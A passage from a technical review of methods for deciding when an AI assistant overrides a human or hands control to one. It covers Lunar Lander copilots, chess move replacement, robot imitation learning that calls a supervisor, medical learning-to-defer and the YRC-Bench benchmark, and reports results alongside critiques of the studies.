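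Tan and colleagues also mapped where each of the four methods overrode the pilot, at similar override rates. The sensor pilot fires a side engine when the lander is to the left or right of the site and does nothing when it is directly above. The two penalty methods overrode the pilot almost entirely to the sides, where it was firing an engine. The 2018 rule also overrode it above the site, which Tan and colleagues consider unnecessary. The rule ignores how much is at stake, so this kind of error would be expected.

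A small grid example shows the effect of the penalty most directly. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. Moves go wrong 20% of the time, either veering to one side or not happening. The simulated human follows a poor route. Tan and colleagues trained six copilots for this human, with penalties of 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. With a high penalty, the copilot overrode the human only where the next step led into the water. Copilots with lower penalties also intervened to shorten the route. Unlike in the driving scenarios of Straitouri and colleagues, only the penalty differed between the copilots, so it alone explains the change.

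### A rule without a penalty

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, object to penalising every override, because an override that prevents a crash then carries the same penalty as a pointless one. They also object that the copilot has to train with a model of the particular pilot it will assist.

Their own rule has no penalty. A program that is given the landing site first learns to fly expertly, then supplies a value for every action. The copilot, which isn't given the site, overrides the pilot only if its own action has a higher value than the pilot's for every possible site. If the lander is about to tip over, for example, straightening it is better wherever the pilot wants to land. If the pilot drifts left, the site may be on the left, so the copilot does nothing.

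McMahan and colleagues compared this rule with the fixed penalty, using the same type of neural network for both copilots:

| | Noisy pilot: success | Noisy pilot: crashes | Laggy pilot: success | Laggy pilot: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 21% | 76% | 61% | 39% |
| Fixed penalty | 58% | 4% | 76% | 8% |
| Override if better for every site | 83% | 0.7% | 96% | 0% |

The comparison reports successes and crashes but not override rates. A copilot with a high penalty for overriding is meant to let some mistakes pass, so part of the gap may reflect the size of the penalty. Still, the result shows that a designer who cares only about landing safely has no reason to limit the number of overrides.

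The argument for rationing overrides is that people dislike losing control. Tan and colleagues don't measure this dislike but use the number of overrides as a stand-in. McMahan and colleagues asked eight people how much control they felt after playing with a version of their rule, without telling them which kind of help they were getting. The players landed successfully in 91.7% of games, compared with 14.0% on their own, and their crash rate fell from 85.8% to 8.2%. They rated their influence over the lander about as highly as when they flew alone. With a copilot that processed every input, they crashed in only 3.6% of games, but they landed successfully in only 68.2% and felt less in control. People may therefore mind overrides much less when each one prevents an obvious disaster, a difference that counting overrides doesn't capture.

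Neither the count nor the ratings measure whether the player is learning to fly. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated students several kinds of help in Lunar Lander. While they had help, students who trained with the 2018 rule scored about as well as students whose copilot was designed to teach, but they landed less well once the help was removed.

### Why the best chess move can be the wrong override

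The rule of McMahan and colleagues values each action as if an expert would fly the rest of the way. This assumption does little harm in Lunar Lander, because the copilot can step in again a fiftieth of a second later, but it does more harm when overrides are scarce.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in chess, with an assistant that may replace a small share of a player's moves. The move chosen by Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, may be a poor replacement because Stockfish evaluates moves as if perfect play will follow, and here the player has to find the moves that follow.

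Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The engine's top-ranked move wins by force, but the player must then find five difficult moves, and a single mistake loses. A player who finds each one 70% of the time will succeed in 0.7⁵ of games, or about 17%. A quieter move leads to a position that is drawn with perfect play, but from which this player scores 0.60 on average against an opponent of similar strength. Left alone, the player would choose among several moves and score 0.45 on average. Playing the best move would therefore lower the player's expected score from 0.45 to 0.17, while the quieter move would raise it to 0.60.

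Narayanan and colleagues define the gain from an override as

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_H(s,a) - V_H(s)$$

*V*_H(*s*) is the expected result if the human plays every move from position *s* onwards. *Q*_H(*s*, *a*) is the expected result if move *a* is played now and the human plays every move after it. In the example, the gain is 0.15 for the quiet move and −0.28 for the engine's move.

The assistant decides before seeing the human's move, so it compares its own move with the average value of the moves the human might play. As a result, it uses some overrides when the human would have played well anyway. If a player makes a good move worth 0.6 in 80% of cases and a blunder worth 0.1 in the rest, the average is 0.5, so overriding with the good move gains 0.1 on average. An assistant that saw the player's choice first, as the copilot in Lunar Lander does, could override only the blunders, gaining 0.5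 each time. It would achieve the same average improvement with a fifth of the overrides.

### One override or several

If the assistant can make only one override in a game, the definition of the gain is exactly right, because the human plays all the remaining moves after the override, as *Q*_H assumes. The best replacement is the move with the highest *Q*_H, and the best position to override is the one with the largest gain.

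Finding that moment is harder in a live game because the assistant doesn't know which positions are still to come. At each move, it has to compare the gain available now with what it could expect by waiting. Narayanan and colleagues note that this is a standard problem in probability theory, called optimal stopping. A copilot with one override left faces the same choice.

If the assistant can make several overrides, *Q*_H is only an approximation, because it leaves out the help that the player will get later. In the example, if the assistant plays the engine's top move and three of the five difficult moves after it, the player has to find the other two and succeeds 49% of the time. If the assistant plays four of the five, the player succeeds 70% of the time. The engine's move then beats the quiet one, if we ignore what the same overrides could add to the quiet position. Playing like an engine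 therefore makes more sense when the assistant can step in more often.

The correct value would be that of the human and the assistant continuing to play together, but it is hard to calculate because it depends on when the assistant will override later, which is what has to be decided. Narayanan and colleagues use *Q*_H instead and override whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. They argue that this is reasonable when overrides are rare, since the game then stays close to what the human would have played. Raising the threshold lowers the override rate, so the threshold works as a penalty on each override and can be set to keep the rate within a limit.

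Tan and colleagues' copilots avoid this approximation. Each one trains in a game where the simulated pilot keeps acting and the copilot can keep overriding, so the values it learns reflect how the two act together. But this training takes a million steps of play with that pilot, while the chess method needs only recordings of people playing without an assistant.

### Simulated games

Narayanan and colleagues further trained an existing chess network on 256 million positions from the chess website Lichess. Given a position and the player's rating, the network predicts the probability that the player will make each move and the expected result of the game. Ratings measure playing strength, with 800 a beginner's level and 2400 that of a very strong player.

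The first test allowed one override. The researchers took 100,000 random positions from games at each of five ratings (800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400). In each position they tried three moves: the player's own, Stockfish's choice, and the one with the highest expected result for a player of that rating. They then simulated 64 continuations of each game, with the network playing both sides at the player's rating.

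The human-aware choice won more often than both of the others at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points at a rating of 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. A strong player can follow up a good engine move, so there is less to gain by choosing an easier one. The leads are small partly because the positions were random, whereas an assistant with one override would save it for a position where it mattered.

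In the second test, the assistant could override repeatedly during a game. The researchers simulated 2,560 full games for each combination of rule, threshold and rating. The human-aware rule did better than Stockfish's moves at override rates of up to 50% for 800-rated players, but only up to 5% for 2400-rated players. In a game where each side makes 40 moves, those limits are 20 overrides and 2 overrides. Above them, Stockfish's moves were better.

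The expert's limit is probably so low because the human-aware rule starts with a lead of only 0.3 points, and the error from ignoring the assistant's later help outweighs that lead once the assistant makes more than a couple of moves. A beginner's moves differ much more from an engine's, so ignoring later help can be a fairly poor approximation and still do better than assuming perfect play.

Each test uses one network both to choose the override and to play out the game. If the network is wrong about how real people handle some kind of position, the simulation will repeat the error and make the choice look correct. The tests show that the method works for players who behave like the network.

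The researchers examined the positions in which the assistant overrode the player, with the override rate set at about 5%. For 800-rated players, positions with a badly exposed enemy king were about 19 percentage points more common among the overrides than elsewhere. For 2400-rated players, king safety was not among the ten largest differences. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this may be because beginners need help finishing an attack and experts don't. If so, the beginner's assistant often acts when the player is winning and about to waste the chance, whereas the Lunar Lander copilot acts mostly when the lander is in trouble.

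### Twenty players, 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues then tested the single override with 20 human players recruited at local chess clubs, 13 rated below 2000 and 7 rated 2000 to 2400. Each played 30 games from positions suited to their rating. Ten games continued from a move typical of human players, ten from Stockfish's move, and ten from the human-aware move. The player then finished the game against the network, with three minutes on the clock plus two seconds per move.

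Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the human-aware move than after either of the other moves. At the lowest ratings, their win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher than after Stockfish's move. In the top group, the win rates after these two moves did not differ.

These leads are far larger than in the simulations because the researchers chose positions that favoured their method. With random positions, the expected difference was at most 2.5 points, and detecting it would have taken tens of thousands of games. They therefore used only positions where the network predicted that the human-aware move would improve on both alternatives by at least 20 points. The study confirms that such positions exist for weaker players and that the network can find them. It doesn't measure how much an assistant would help over a whole game.

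Choosing positions in this way may also explain the result for the top group. At a rating of 2400, the average lead over Stockfish is only 0.3 points, so a position with a predicted lead of 20 is very unusual, and some of those predictions will be wrong. If the predictions came from the 64 simulated continuations, chance would add more error, since a win rate based on 64 games is typically off by about 6 points. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that their simulations underrate Stockfish's moves for strong players and overrate them for weak ones. With only about 70 games for each kind of move, the study could also easily have missed a real advantage of 10 points.

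The players also never experienced an override. Each game began with the chosen move already on the board, and the player took over from there. In a real game, a person whose move has just been replaced may have been following a different plan, and they may not understand the new move or may resent it. Narayanan and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people follow every recommendation, since users of a real assistant might not.

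## Robots that call a human supervisor

The assistants in Lunar Lander and chess leave a person in control and limit how often the machine intervenes. A warehouse robot instead acts on its own by default, and its supervisor has little time to help because they have other work to do and perhaps other robots to look after.

Many of these robots learn by imitation. A person demonstrates the task a few dozen times, and a neural network learns to predict the person's action in each state. But a small error can put the robot in a state the demonstrations didn't cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. The DAgger algorithm corrects this by having the supervisor give the right action for every state the robot visits, which takes a lot of human time. Later methods instead have the supervisor take the controls for a while, and add only those actions to the training data. In HG-DAgger, the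 person decides when to take over, so they have to watch constantly, while in SafeDAgger and its successors the robot decides when to call. A call can rescue the current attempt and provide new training data.

### What a call costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the supervisor as time:

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

*C* is the number of switches in either direction, *D* is the number of actions the supervisor takes, and *L* is how long one switch takes, measured in actions. *L* is the switching cost, and each human action has a control cost of 1. The total is 20*L* + 20 for a supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each, and 4*L* + 20 for one who takes over twice for ten actions each. If a switch takes as long as five actions, because the supervisor has to put down other work and walk over, the totals are 120 and 40.

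### Why two thresholds prevent rapid switching

SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. The robot calls the supervisor when the classifier predicts that it would, and takes control back as soon as the prediction changes. If the difference hovers around the threshold, control switches back and forth between them.

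LazyDAgger calls the supervisor in the same way but returns control differently. While the supervisor is acting, the program can measure the difference between the supervisor's action and the one the robot would have taken, rather than predict it. The robot takes over again only after this difference falls below a second, stricter threshold.

Suppose the robot calls at a difference of 0.5 and takes control back below 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that the predictions are correct and that the difference follows the same course whoever acts:

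| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One threshold (0.5) | Robot | Human | Robot | Human | Robot | Human | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Two thresholds (0.5 and 0.2) | Robot | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Robot |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of switches from six to two but raises the number of human actions from three to seven. Small movements around 0.5 no longer cause repeated switching, because the difference has to fall below 0.2 before the robot takes over and climb back to 0.5 before it calls the human again. Thermostats use the same method to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

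The burden is 6*L* + 3 with one threshold and 2*L* + 7 with two, so the second threshold saves time only if a switch takes longer than one action.

### Fewer switches, longer interventions

In three simulated tasks in which a robot learns to run or walk, with a trained program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger switched control between robot and supervisor 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. In the first task, LazyDAgger put less total burden on the supervisor however long a switch took. In the second and third, it did so only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively. SafeDAgger requested far fewer supervisor actions in the third task, though its robot also performed worse.

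These reductions can't be attributed to the second threshold alone. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions, so that the robot encounters more situations close to the ones it finds difficult, and Hoque and colleagues raised its calling threshold to reduce calls. When they tried a grid of settings, performance and burden were less sensitive to the return threshold than to the calling threshold.

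Another experiment used a real robot arm, which had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. A person supplied moves by clicking on an image. In ten trials of each method, the robot never succeeded alone. It succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, but used 43 human actions instead of 34. The two thresholds were equal in this experiment, so the improvement must have come from how each method judges the difference between the robot's and the human's actions during the human's turn. LazyDAgger measures it, while SafeDAgger predicts it. SafeDAgger's predictions often ended the human's turn too early.

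### Unfamiliar states and likely failures

The size of the difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's is a poor guide to danger. A large difference may be harmless while a gripper is moving through empty space, but a small one can ruin the attempt when the gripper is closing on an object. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two other signals to decide when to call the supervisor.

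The first is novelty, the variance among the actions that five networks propose, averaged over the components of the action. Each network learns to imitate the supervisor from a different random sample of the same data. The networks propose nearly the same action in familiar states, but their proposals differ more in unfamiliar states, where the training data constrain them less.

The second signal is risk, the estimated chance that the robot will fail if left alone. A further network learns a value *Q* between 0 and 1 by moving its estimate towards

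$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state} \\ \gamma\, Q(s', \pi_M(s')) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s′* is the next state, π_M(*s′*) is the robot's own action there, and γ is 0.9999, so a long route to the goal lowers the value only slightly. Risk, defined as 1 − *Q*, can identify problems that novelty does not, such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg it should slide over. The robot may have been in that position many times and still be unable to get out.

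The robot calls the supervisor if either signal exceeds its threshold. It takes control back when its action is close enough to the supervisor's and the risk is below a stricter threshold. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, robots trained with both signals later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either signal lowered this to 49.

### Setting the thresholds from a chosen rate

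LazyDAgger's thresholds need tuning by hand, and each new setting means more work for the supervisor. ThriftyDAgger needs only a target rate α from the user, the share of steps at which the robot should call. It ranks the states the robot has visited by risk and sets the calling threshold so that a share α of them exceed it. If the robot has visited 10,000 states and α is 1%, the threshold lies just below the 100 riskiest. It sets the novelty threshold the same way. The risk threshold for the robot to take control back is the median risk over visited states, and the limit on the difference between actions is the average difference over states where the supervisor acted. The program updates the calling thresholds after every attempt.

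This ranking does not account for how well the supervisor would do, so the robot may call the supervisor in a state where the human would fail too, as with the blurred X-ray.

The target also limits only how often calls begin. In the peg task, with a target of 1%, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. But each call led to a long intervention, and the supervisor made 4,153 of the 10,000 actions during training:

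| Method | Human share of training actions | Success alone afterwards | Success with a supervisor available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 15% | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 10% | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 17% | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 42% | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude from the higher success rate that ThriftyDAgger times human interventions at least as well as an expert who watches the whole time. However, its robot also learned from more than twice as many human corrections as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. On a second task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger again used more corrections and did about as well, with 52 successes to HG-DAgger's 56.

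The last column shows how much a team's success depends on the robot's decision to call. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot failed about a quarter of the time alone but never when a supervisor was available. With LazyDAgger, the robot did little better with a supervisor than alone, presumably because it often failed without calling.

### Three robots and a card game

Ten people, some with no background in robotics, each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. When no robot needed help, they played a game of finding matching pairs of cards, which stood in for other work that needs concentration. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and didn't play. Each session lasted 350 steps, and everyone tried all four methods in random order. The averages per session were:

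| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs. People spent 365 seconds operating the robots, compared with 415 for LazyDAgger and 448 for SafeDAgger. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Supervising three robots still took 179 human actions in 350 steps, or about half of one person's time, so one person could not have supervised many more robots at this level of skill.

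In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by camera images. After training, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a gap that chance could easily produce. A robot trained only on the 25 initial demonstrations never succeeded. With a supervisor available, both methods succeeded in all 15 attempts and needed six interventions. The supervisor took 23 actions in total with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger, which also required the supervisor to watch every attempt from start to finish.

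In all these tasks, the robot could wait for the supervisor. LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause during a handover, and the simulated peg task stopped until the person pressed a key. A drone or a car in traffic usually can't pause, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a supervisor responds late in an emergency.

### When people actually step in

Researchers often test such methods on simulated supervisors, which commonly take over when the robot's current action is bad enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumption with the behaviour of eight people experienced in operating robots. They supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps.

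In the steps before people intervened, the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had moved further from it. The quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not they intervened. The researchers built a model that predicts an intervention when estimated progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. In the best-fitting version, the robot had to move clearly further from success over nine steps to cross that threshold, so one that had only stopped making progress would not have crossed it.

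On held-out test data, the progress model predicted 61% of interventions, and 17.5% of its predictions were right; the rest were false alarms. For a model based on single bad actions, the figures were 45% and 11%, and for random guessing both were 8%. According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the instructions may have produced part of the result.

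People's corrections were also far from ideal. After a correcting action, the shortest route to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in planned demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the person left the robot further from the goal than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. This is a problem for LazyDAgger, which treats any large difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's as the robot's mistake.

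Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the value of actions taken during an intervention, but keeps the bonus out of the value of earlier states. Otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble to receive the bonus. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the best alternative. People controlled the robot for 18% of training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the alternative.

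### Learning when to call

ThriftyDAgger's target rate for calls stays the same however much help the robot needs, so a robot that has mastered its task still calls about the riskiest 1% of states. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to predict whether the robot's action would differ enough from the human's for the human to step in. As the robot learns to match the human, the network predicts less need for intervention and the robot calls less often. The paper reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human takeover cost and learning efficiency.

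Xue, An and Yan present a system called AGSA in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (ICLR 2025). A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to call the person. After each call, the person says whether it was warranted, controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, and says whether this intervention went better than the previous one. The gating agent uses these ratings to learn the long-term value of calling and of not calling in each state, and picks the option with the higher value. The robot learns from rewards and never imitates the person. It receives −1 for the step just before each call and 0 for its other steps, which penalizes it for needing help.

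Students with little or no experience of a driving simulator used it to train cars under AGSA and several other methods. The researchers added random delays to the controls to make the students' help less reliable. AGSA used 7,900 steps of human attention, whereas two methods that need a human to watch constantly used 20,000. Its cars completed 40% of test drives, compared with 17% and 19% for those two methods. They had more safety violations per drive than the better of the two, 5.8 against 3.9, but they also earned over 50% more reward per drive, which suggests that they got further.

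AGSA's results also show that long interventions, which LazyDAgger favors, can lower scores. With simulated supervisors, lengthening each intervention from 4 steps to 10 cut the average score in one task from 94 to 31. The researchers suggest that an unskilled supervisor who stays in control longer is more likely to end the attempt in failure.

The newest methods look for stalled progress, as the people in the Q-OIL study did. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a general-purpose model estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot calls the supervisor if the estimate drops sharply over a short period, as when an object slips from the gripper, or fails to rise over a longer one. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed attempts in which the robot called and the share of successful attempts in which it didn't. At its best settings, Reward-DAgger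 scored at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, higher than ThriftyDAgger and the other methods tested. One group of settings, chosen in simulation, then worked on four real tasks without further tuning.

### Replacing the supervisor's help

Once a program can detect that a robot is stuck, it can also try to free the robot without calling anyone. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, estimate the value *V* of the robot's situation on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute

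$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i \left[ \epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1}) \right]$$

The term ε is the progress expected at each step, so the sum measures how far the last *K* steps have fallen short of it, with less weight on older steps. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the value has not changed for five steps. Without the weights, the shortfall is 0.1. *R* is then 0.08 if *V* is 0.2, but only 0.01 if *V* is 0.9. The lower *R* near the goal avoids interrupting a robot that is about to finish, but it could also delay help for one that is stuck there.

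When the predicted *R* crosses a threshold, the system finds a similar situation among past interventions and steers the robot towards a better state that it later reached in that case. On five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, a standard method in which a person makes all the corrections. The trained robots succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL.

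UniIntervene's recovery behaviour stays fixed while the robot improves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, instead learn during training which of three controllers should act: the robot's own policy, a program that steers back to a successful demonstration, or a program that carries out a structured plan for the task. Each call to either program incurs a penalty, and all three controllers incur a penalty that grows with how long they act. The system occasionally makes the robot work without help for a while, because it might otherwise keep choosing the reliable programs and fail to detect that the robot had improved.

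On a task of moving a ring, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from 0% to 88%. Over five tasks, the trained robots succeeded in 89.7% of attempts and people were in control for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 83.7% and 54% for HIL-SERL. Part of the difference in human control may reflect how the operators behaved. On wiping a whiteboard, a task in both papers, people controlled the HIL-SERL robot for 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second.

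People and programs together controlled the robots in UniIntervene++ for 56% of training steps, so the robots didn't need less help overall. Most of the help came from the two programs. When Lin and colleagues removed the structured plan on two tasks, success fell to zero on both. The 0.77% counts only the steps on which a person steered, so it leaves out any work of preparing such a plan for a new task. It also leaves out time spent watching for unsafe movements, which somebody still has to do because UniIntervene++ has no option to call a human. Robots that call for help were meant to remove that burden.

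## Yielding to an expert in medical treatment and in unfamiliar environments

When a robot fails to thread a ring over a peg, a person can usually finish the job, but a wrong medical treatment may do irreversible harm. The best time for a machine to hand over to a doctor may therefore be while the patient still looks well. *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proposes a way to find that time. At each step, the machine either follows a fixed treatment policy or leaves the decision to a clinician.

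### Deferring before the harm appears

The method compares two expected totals, which count rewards instead of costs, so higher is better. *V*_defer is the expected reward from now until the end of treatment if the clinician makes the current decision. *V*_act is the same total if the machine makes it. Both totals allow the machine to defer again later. With a constant cost *c* for each decision by the clinician, the machine should yield if

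$$V_{\text{defer}} - c > V_{\text{act}}$$

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented illness that has eight stages, numbered 0 to 7. Each step earns 1 point, except in stage 6, where it loses 5. In stages 2 to 4, the machine tends to choose the treatment that makes stage 6 more likely, but the patient still earns 1 point per step in those stages.

Suppose that in stage 4 the machine's choice leads to stage 6 half the time and the clinician's choice only 10% of the time. Entering stage 6 instead of another stage loses 6 points. If everything afterwards is equal, deferring in stage 4 gains an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points, so the machine yields there as long as *c* is below 2.4. A rule based only on the immediate reward lets the machine act in stage 4 and calls the clinician in stage 6, when the 6 points are already lost.

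The machine doesn't always yield early, because *V*_act includes the option to defer later. If the clinician could still steer the patient away from stage 6 one step later, waiting would lose almost nothing, and the machine would keep control for now. Deferring early is worthwhile only where the machine's next action would do harm that the clinician couldn't undo.

### Many possible patients

Nobody knows exactly how a patient will respond, so the method estimates this from records of past treatment. It keeps separate estimates for each time step because responses can change, for instance when a virus becomes resistant to a drug. It then draws 200 models of the patient that are plausible given the records, and calculates both totals under each one. The machine yields if deferring is better by more than *c* in a large enough share of the models:

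$$P\left(V_{\text{defer}} - c > V_{\text{act}}\right) > \tau$$

If deferring wins in 50 of the 200 models, the share is 25%. The machine yields if τ is 0.2 and keeps control if τ is 0.4. A low τ therefore makes it cautious, since it yields even when most of the models favour the machine. (The printed algorithm in the 2021 version has the inequality between the two totals the wrong way round, but the definition is correct.)

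This rule counts the models that predict a loss, regardless of how large the predicted gains and losses are. Suppose 20 of the 200 models predict that the machine's action will lose 100 points compared with deferring, and the other 180 predict that it will gain 1. On average the action loses 9.1 points, but only 10% of the models predict a loss, so with τ at 0.2 the machine acts. For rare disasters, comparing the average totals would be safer.

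The method also shows the clinician why the outcome is uncertain. It splits the variance of the final outcome into a part that comes from not knowing the right model, which more data could reduce, and a part that comes from chance in the illness itself. In one sample case from each of three simulations, model uncertainty made up between 1% and 9% of the total. Joshi and colleagues suggest that when model uncertainty is large, the clinician might consult colleagues instead of following their usual practice.

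### Tests on simulated patients

Besides the invented illness, the 2021 tests used a simulator of sepsis in diabetic patients and one of type 1 diabetes, where the decisions concern insulin. The researchers gave the machine a known flaw in each. In the sepsis simulator, its policy deteriorates to random treatment from the third step. In the diabetes simulator, it treats at random between about 8 and 13 hours into the day. The "clinician" in both is a program, a slightly randomised version of a learned policy that gets worse over time.

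| Average total reward | Invented illness | Sepsis | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 4.88 | −0.83 | 25.8 |
| Defers on immediate reward only | 4.87 | −0.39 | 64.9 |
| Full method, assuming responses never change | 5.94 | −1.46 | 50.4 |
| Full method | 5.85 | −0.34 | 65.2 |

The full method beat the machine alone in all three settings. But looking ahead made a large difference only in the invented illness, which the researchers designed so that the harm appears later. In the diabetes simulator, random insulin doses soon affect the patient's blood sugar, and the rule based on immediate reward did about as well as the full method.

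Allowing for changing responses mattered more. The version that ignored change did slightly better on the invented illness, where it could pool data from all time steps. On sepsis it did worse than the machine alone, although the text says it outperformed the other methods on every dataset. So a machine with a wrong model of the patient can defer at the wrong times and do worse than if it had never deferred.

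These results don't show whether the pair did better than the clinician alone, because the 2021 comparison has no row for that.

A later version of the paper adds records of 32,960 people with HIV, followed for 14 years on average. The machine's policy is a first-line drug therapy, and the "expert" is another course of therapy supplied by the researchers' clinical collaborators. In one case study, the expert's therapy is the second-line treatment that guidelines recommend after resistance develops. The machine became more likely to defer to the expert when treatment was failing or resistance had appeared. Using one model of the patient instead of 200 made little difference in the simulators but gave clearly worse results on the HIV data, where the right model is harder to identify.

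The researchers did not use the method to treat patients. They scored each policy in a model fitted to the records, and they note that a biased model would bias the scores. Such a model may be biased because the records reflect doctors' choices about which patients got which treatment, according to *Medical world models* (2026), a review of these simulators. A policy learned from the records therefore needs testing on new patients before anyone relies on it.

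### What raising *c* does

As in the three-decision example, a higher charge *c* first ends the handovers that gain the least. If the clinician really was better, the patient then does worse. Joshi and colleagues advise a lower *c* in critical care, where mistakes do more harm.

They tried 11 values of *c* from 0 to 10 and reported each method at the settings that scored best. The score includes only the patient's rewards, not *c*, so this choice gives no weight to the clinician's time. For the full method, the best value was 0.01 in both the invented illness and the diabetes simulator, which puts almost no penalty on using the clinician. For HIV it was 0.5. A hospital that wanted to use less of its doctors' time would have to choose a higher value and accept some loss in outcomes.

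At each step, this method either defers the whole decision or does not defer at all. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) instead lets a program rule out some treatments and leave the choice among the rest to someone else.

### Learning to ask without ever practising

The medical method gets the clinician's policy from records. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine trained without the expert's policy. The machine has mastered its training tasks and never needed help with them. It then faces harder or unfamiliar tasks, where an expert is available for the first time. At every step it must decide whether to act or yield, and it can take control back after yielding. The researchers call this problem YRC, for learning to yield and request control, and their test environments YRC-Bench.

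The benchmark has 19 environments. Three are small grid worlds, where the machine might learn to find a key and open a door in a 5-by-5 grid, then have to do it in an 8-by-8 grid. Eleven are video games whose levels become harder and less predictable. In the other five, a robot arm follows instructions such as stacking blocks, and the test tasks use new colours or shapes.

The expert is always a program. In the grids and games, it is a policy trained on the test tasks themselves, and for the robot arm, a set of hand-written rules with access to the solution. The program responds immediately and doesn't get tired, so we can't learn from the benchmark how people would cope with being called.

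### A charge that fits every game

Tan and colleagues' penalty for overrides was hard to set because each game awards points differently. YRC-Bench avoids this by measuring the charge in units of the expert's own performance. On each step that the expert acts, the score is

$$r = R(s,a) - \alpha \bar R$$

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward from the task, and *R̄* is the expert's average reward per action on the test tasks. The user picks α between 0 and 1. (The printed formula subtracts the charge on every step, whoever acts, but the text describes it as the cost of querying the expert.)

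Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so *R̄* is 0.2. With α at 0.5, each expert step subtracts 0.1 from the score, so an expert who handles the whole task scores 10 − 5 = 5. If the machine could earn the same 10 points while yielding to the expert for only 10 of the 50 steps, the pair would score 9. With α at 1, an expert who handles the whole task scores zero.

Because users will disagree about α, Danesh and colleagues test each policy at six values and plot its average score against α. They summarise the result as the area under this curve, which makes policies easy to compare but can hide what matters to a particular user. If the machine alone earns 4 points in the example, it beats the expert alone whenever α is above 0.6. The expert alone still has the larger area, so a user whose experts are expensive would choose the wrong policy by comparing areas.

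### Rehearsing with stand-ins

Most of the methods yield when some measure crosses a threshold, which has to be set before the machine has encountered the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues set it by simulating the test. They train a weaker copy of the machine, use the fully trained machine as the expert, and treat the training tasks as if they were new. They then use the threshold that works best for this pair in the real test.

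The rehearsal requires some idea of how badly the machine will do on the test tasks, so that the weak copy can be made to do about as badly. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable copy, which probably makes the method look more reliable than it would be in general.

They compared 23 methods, including:

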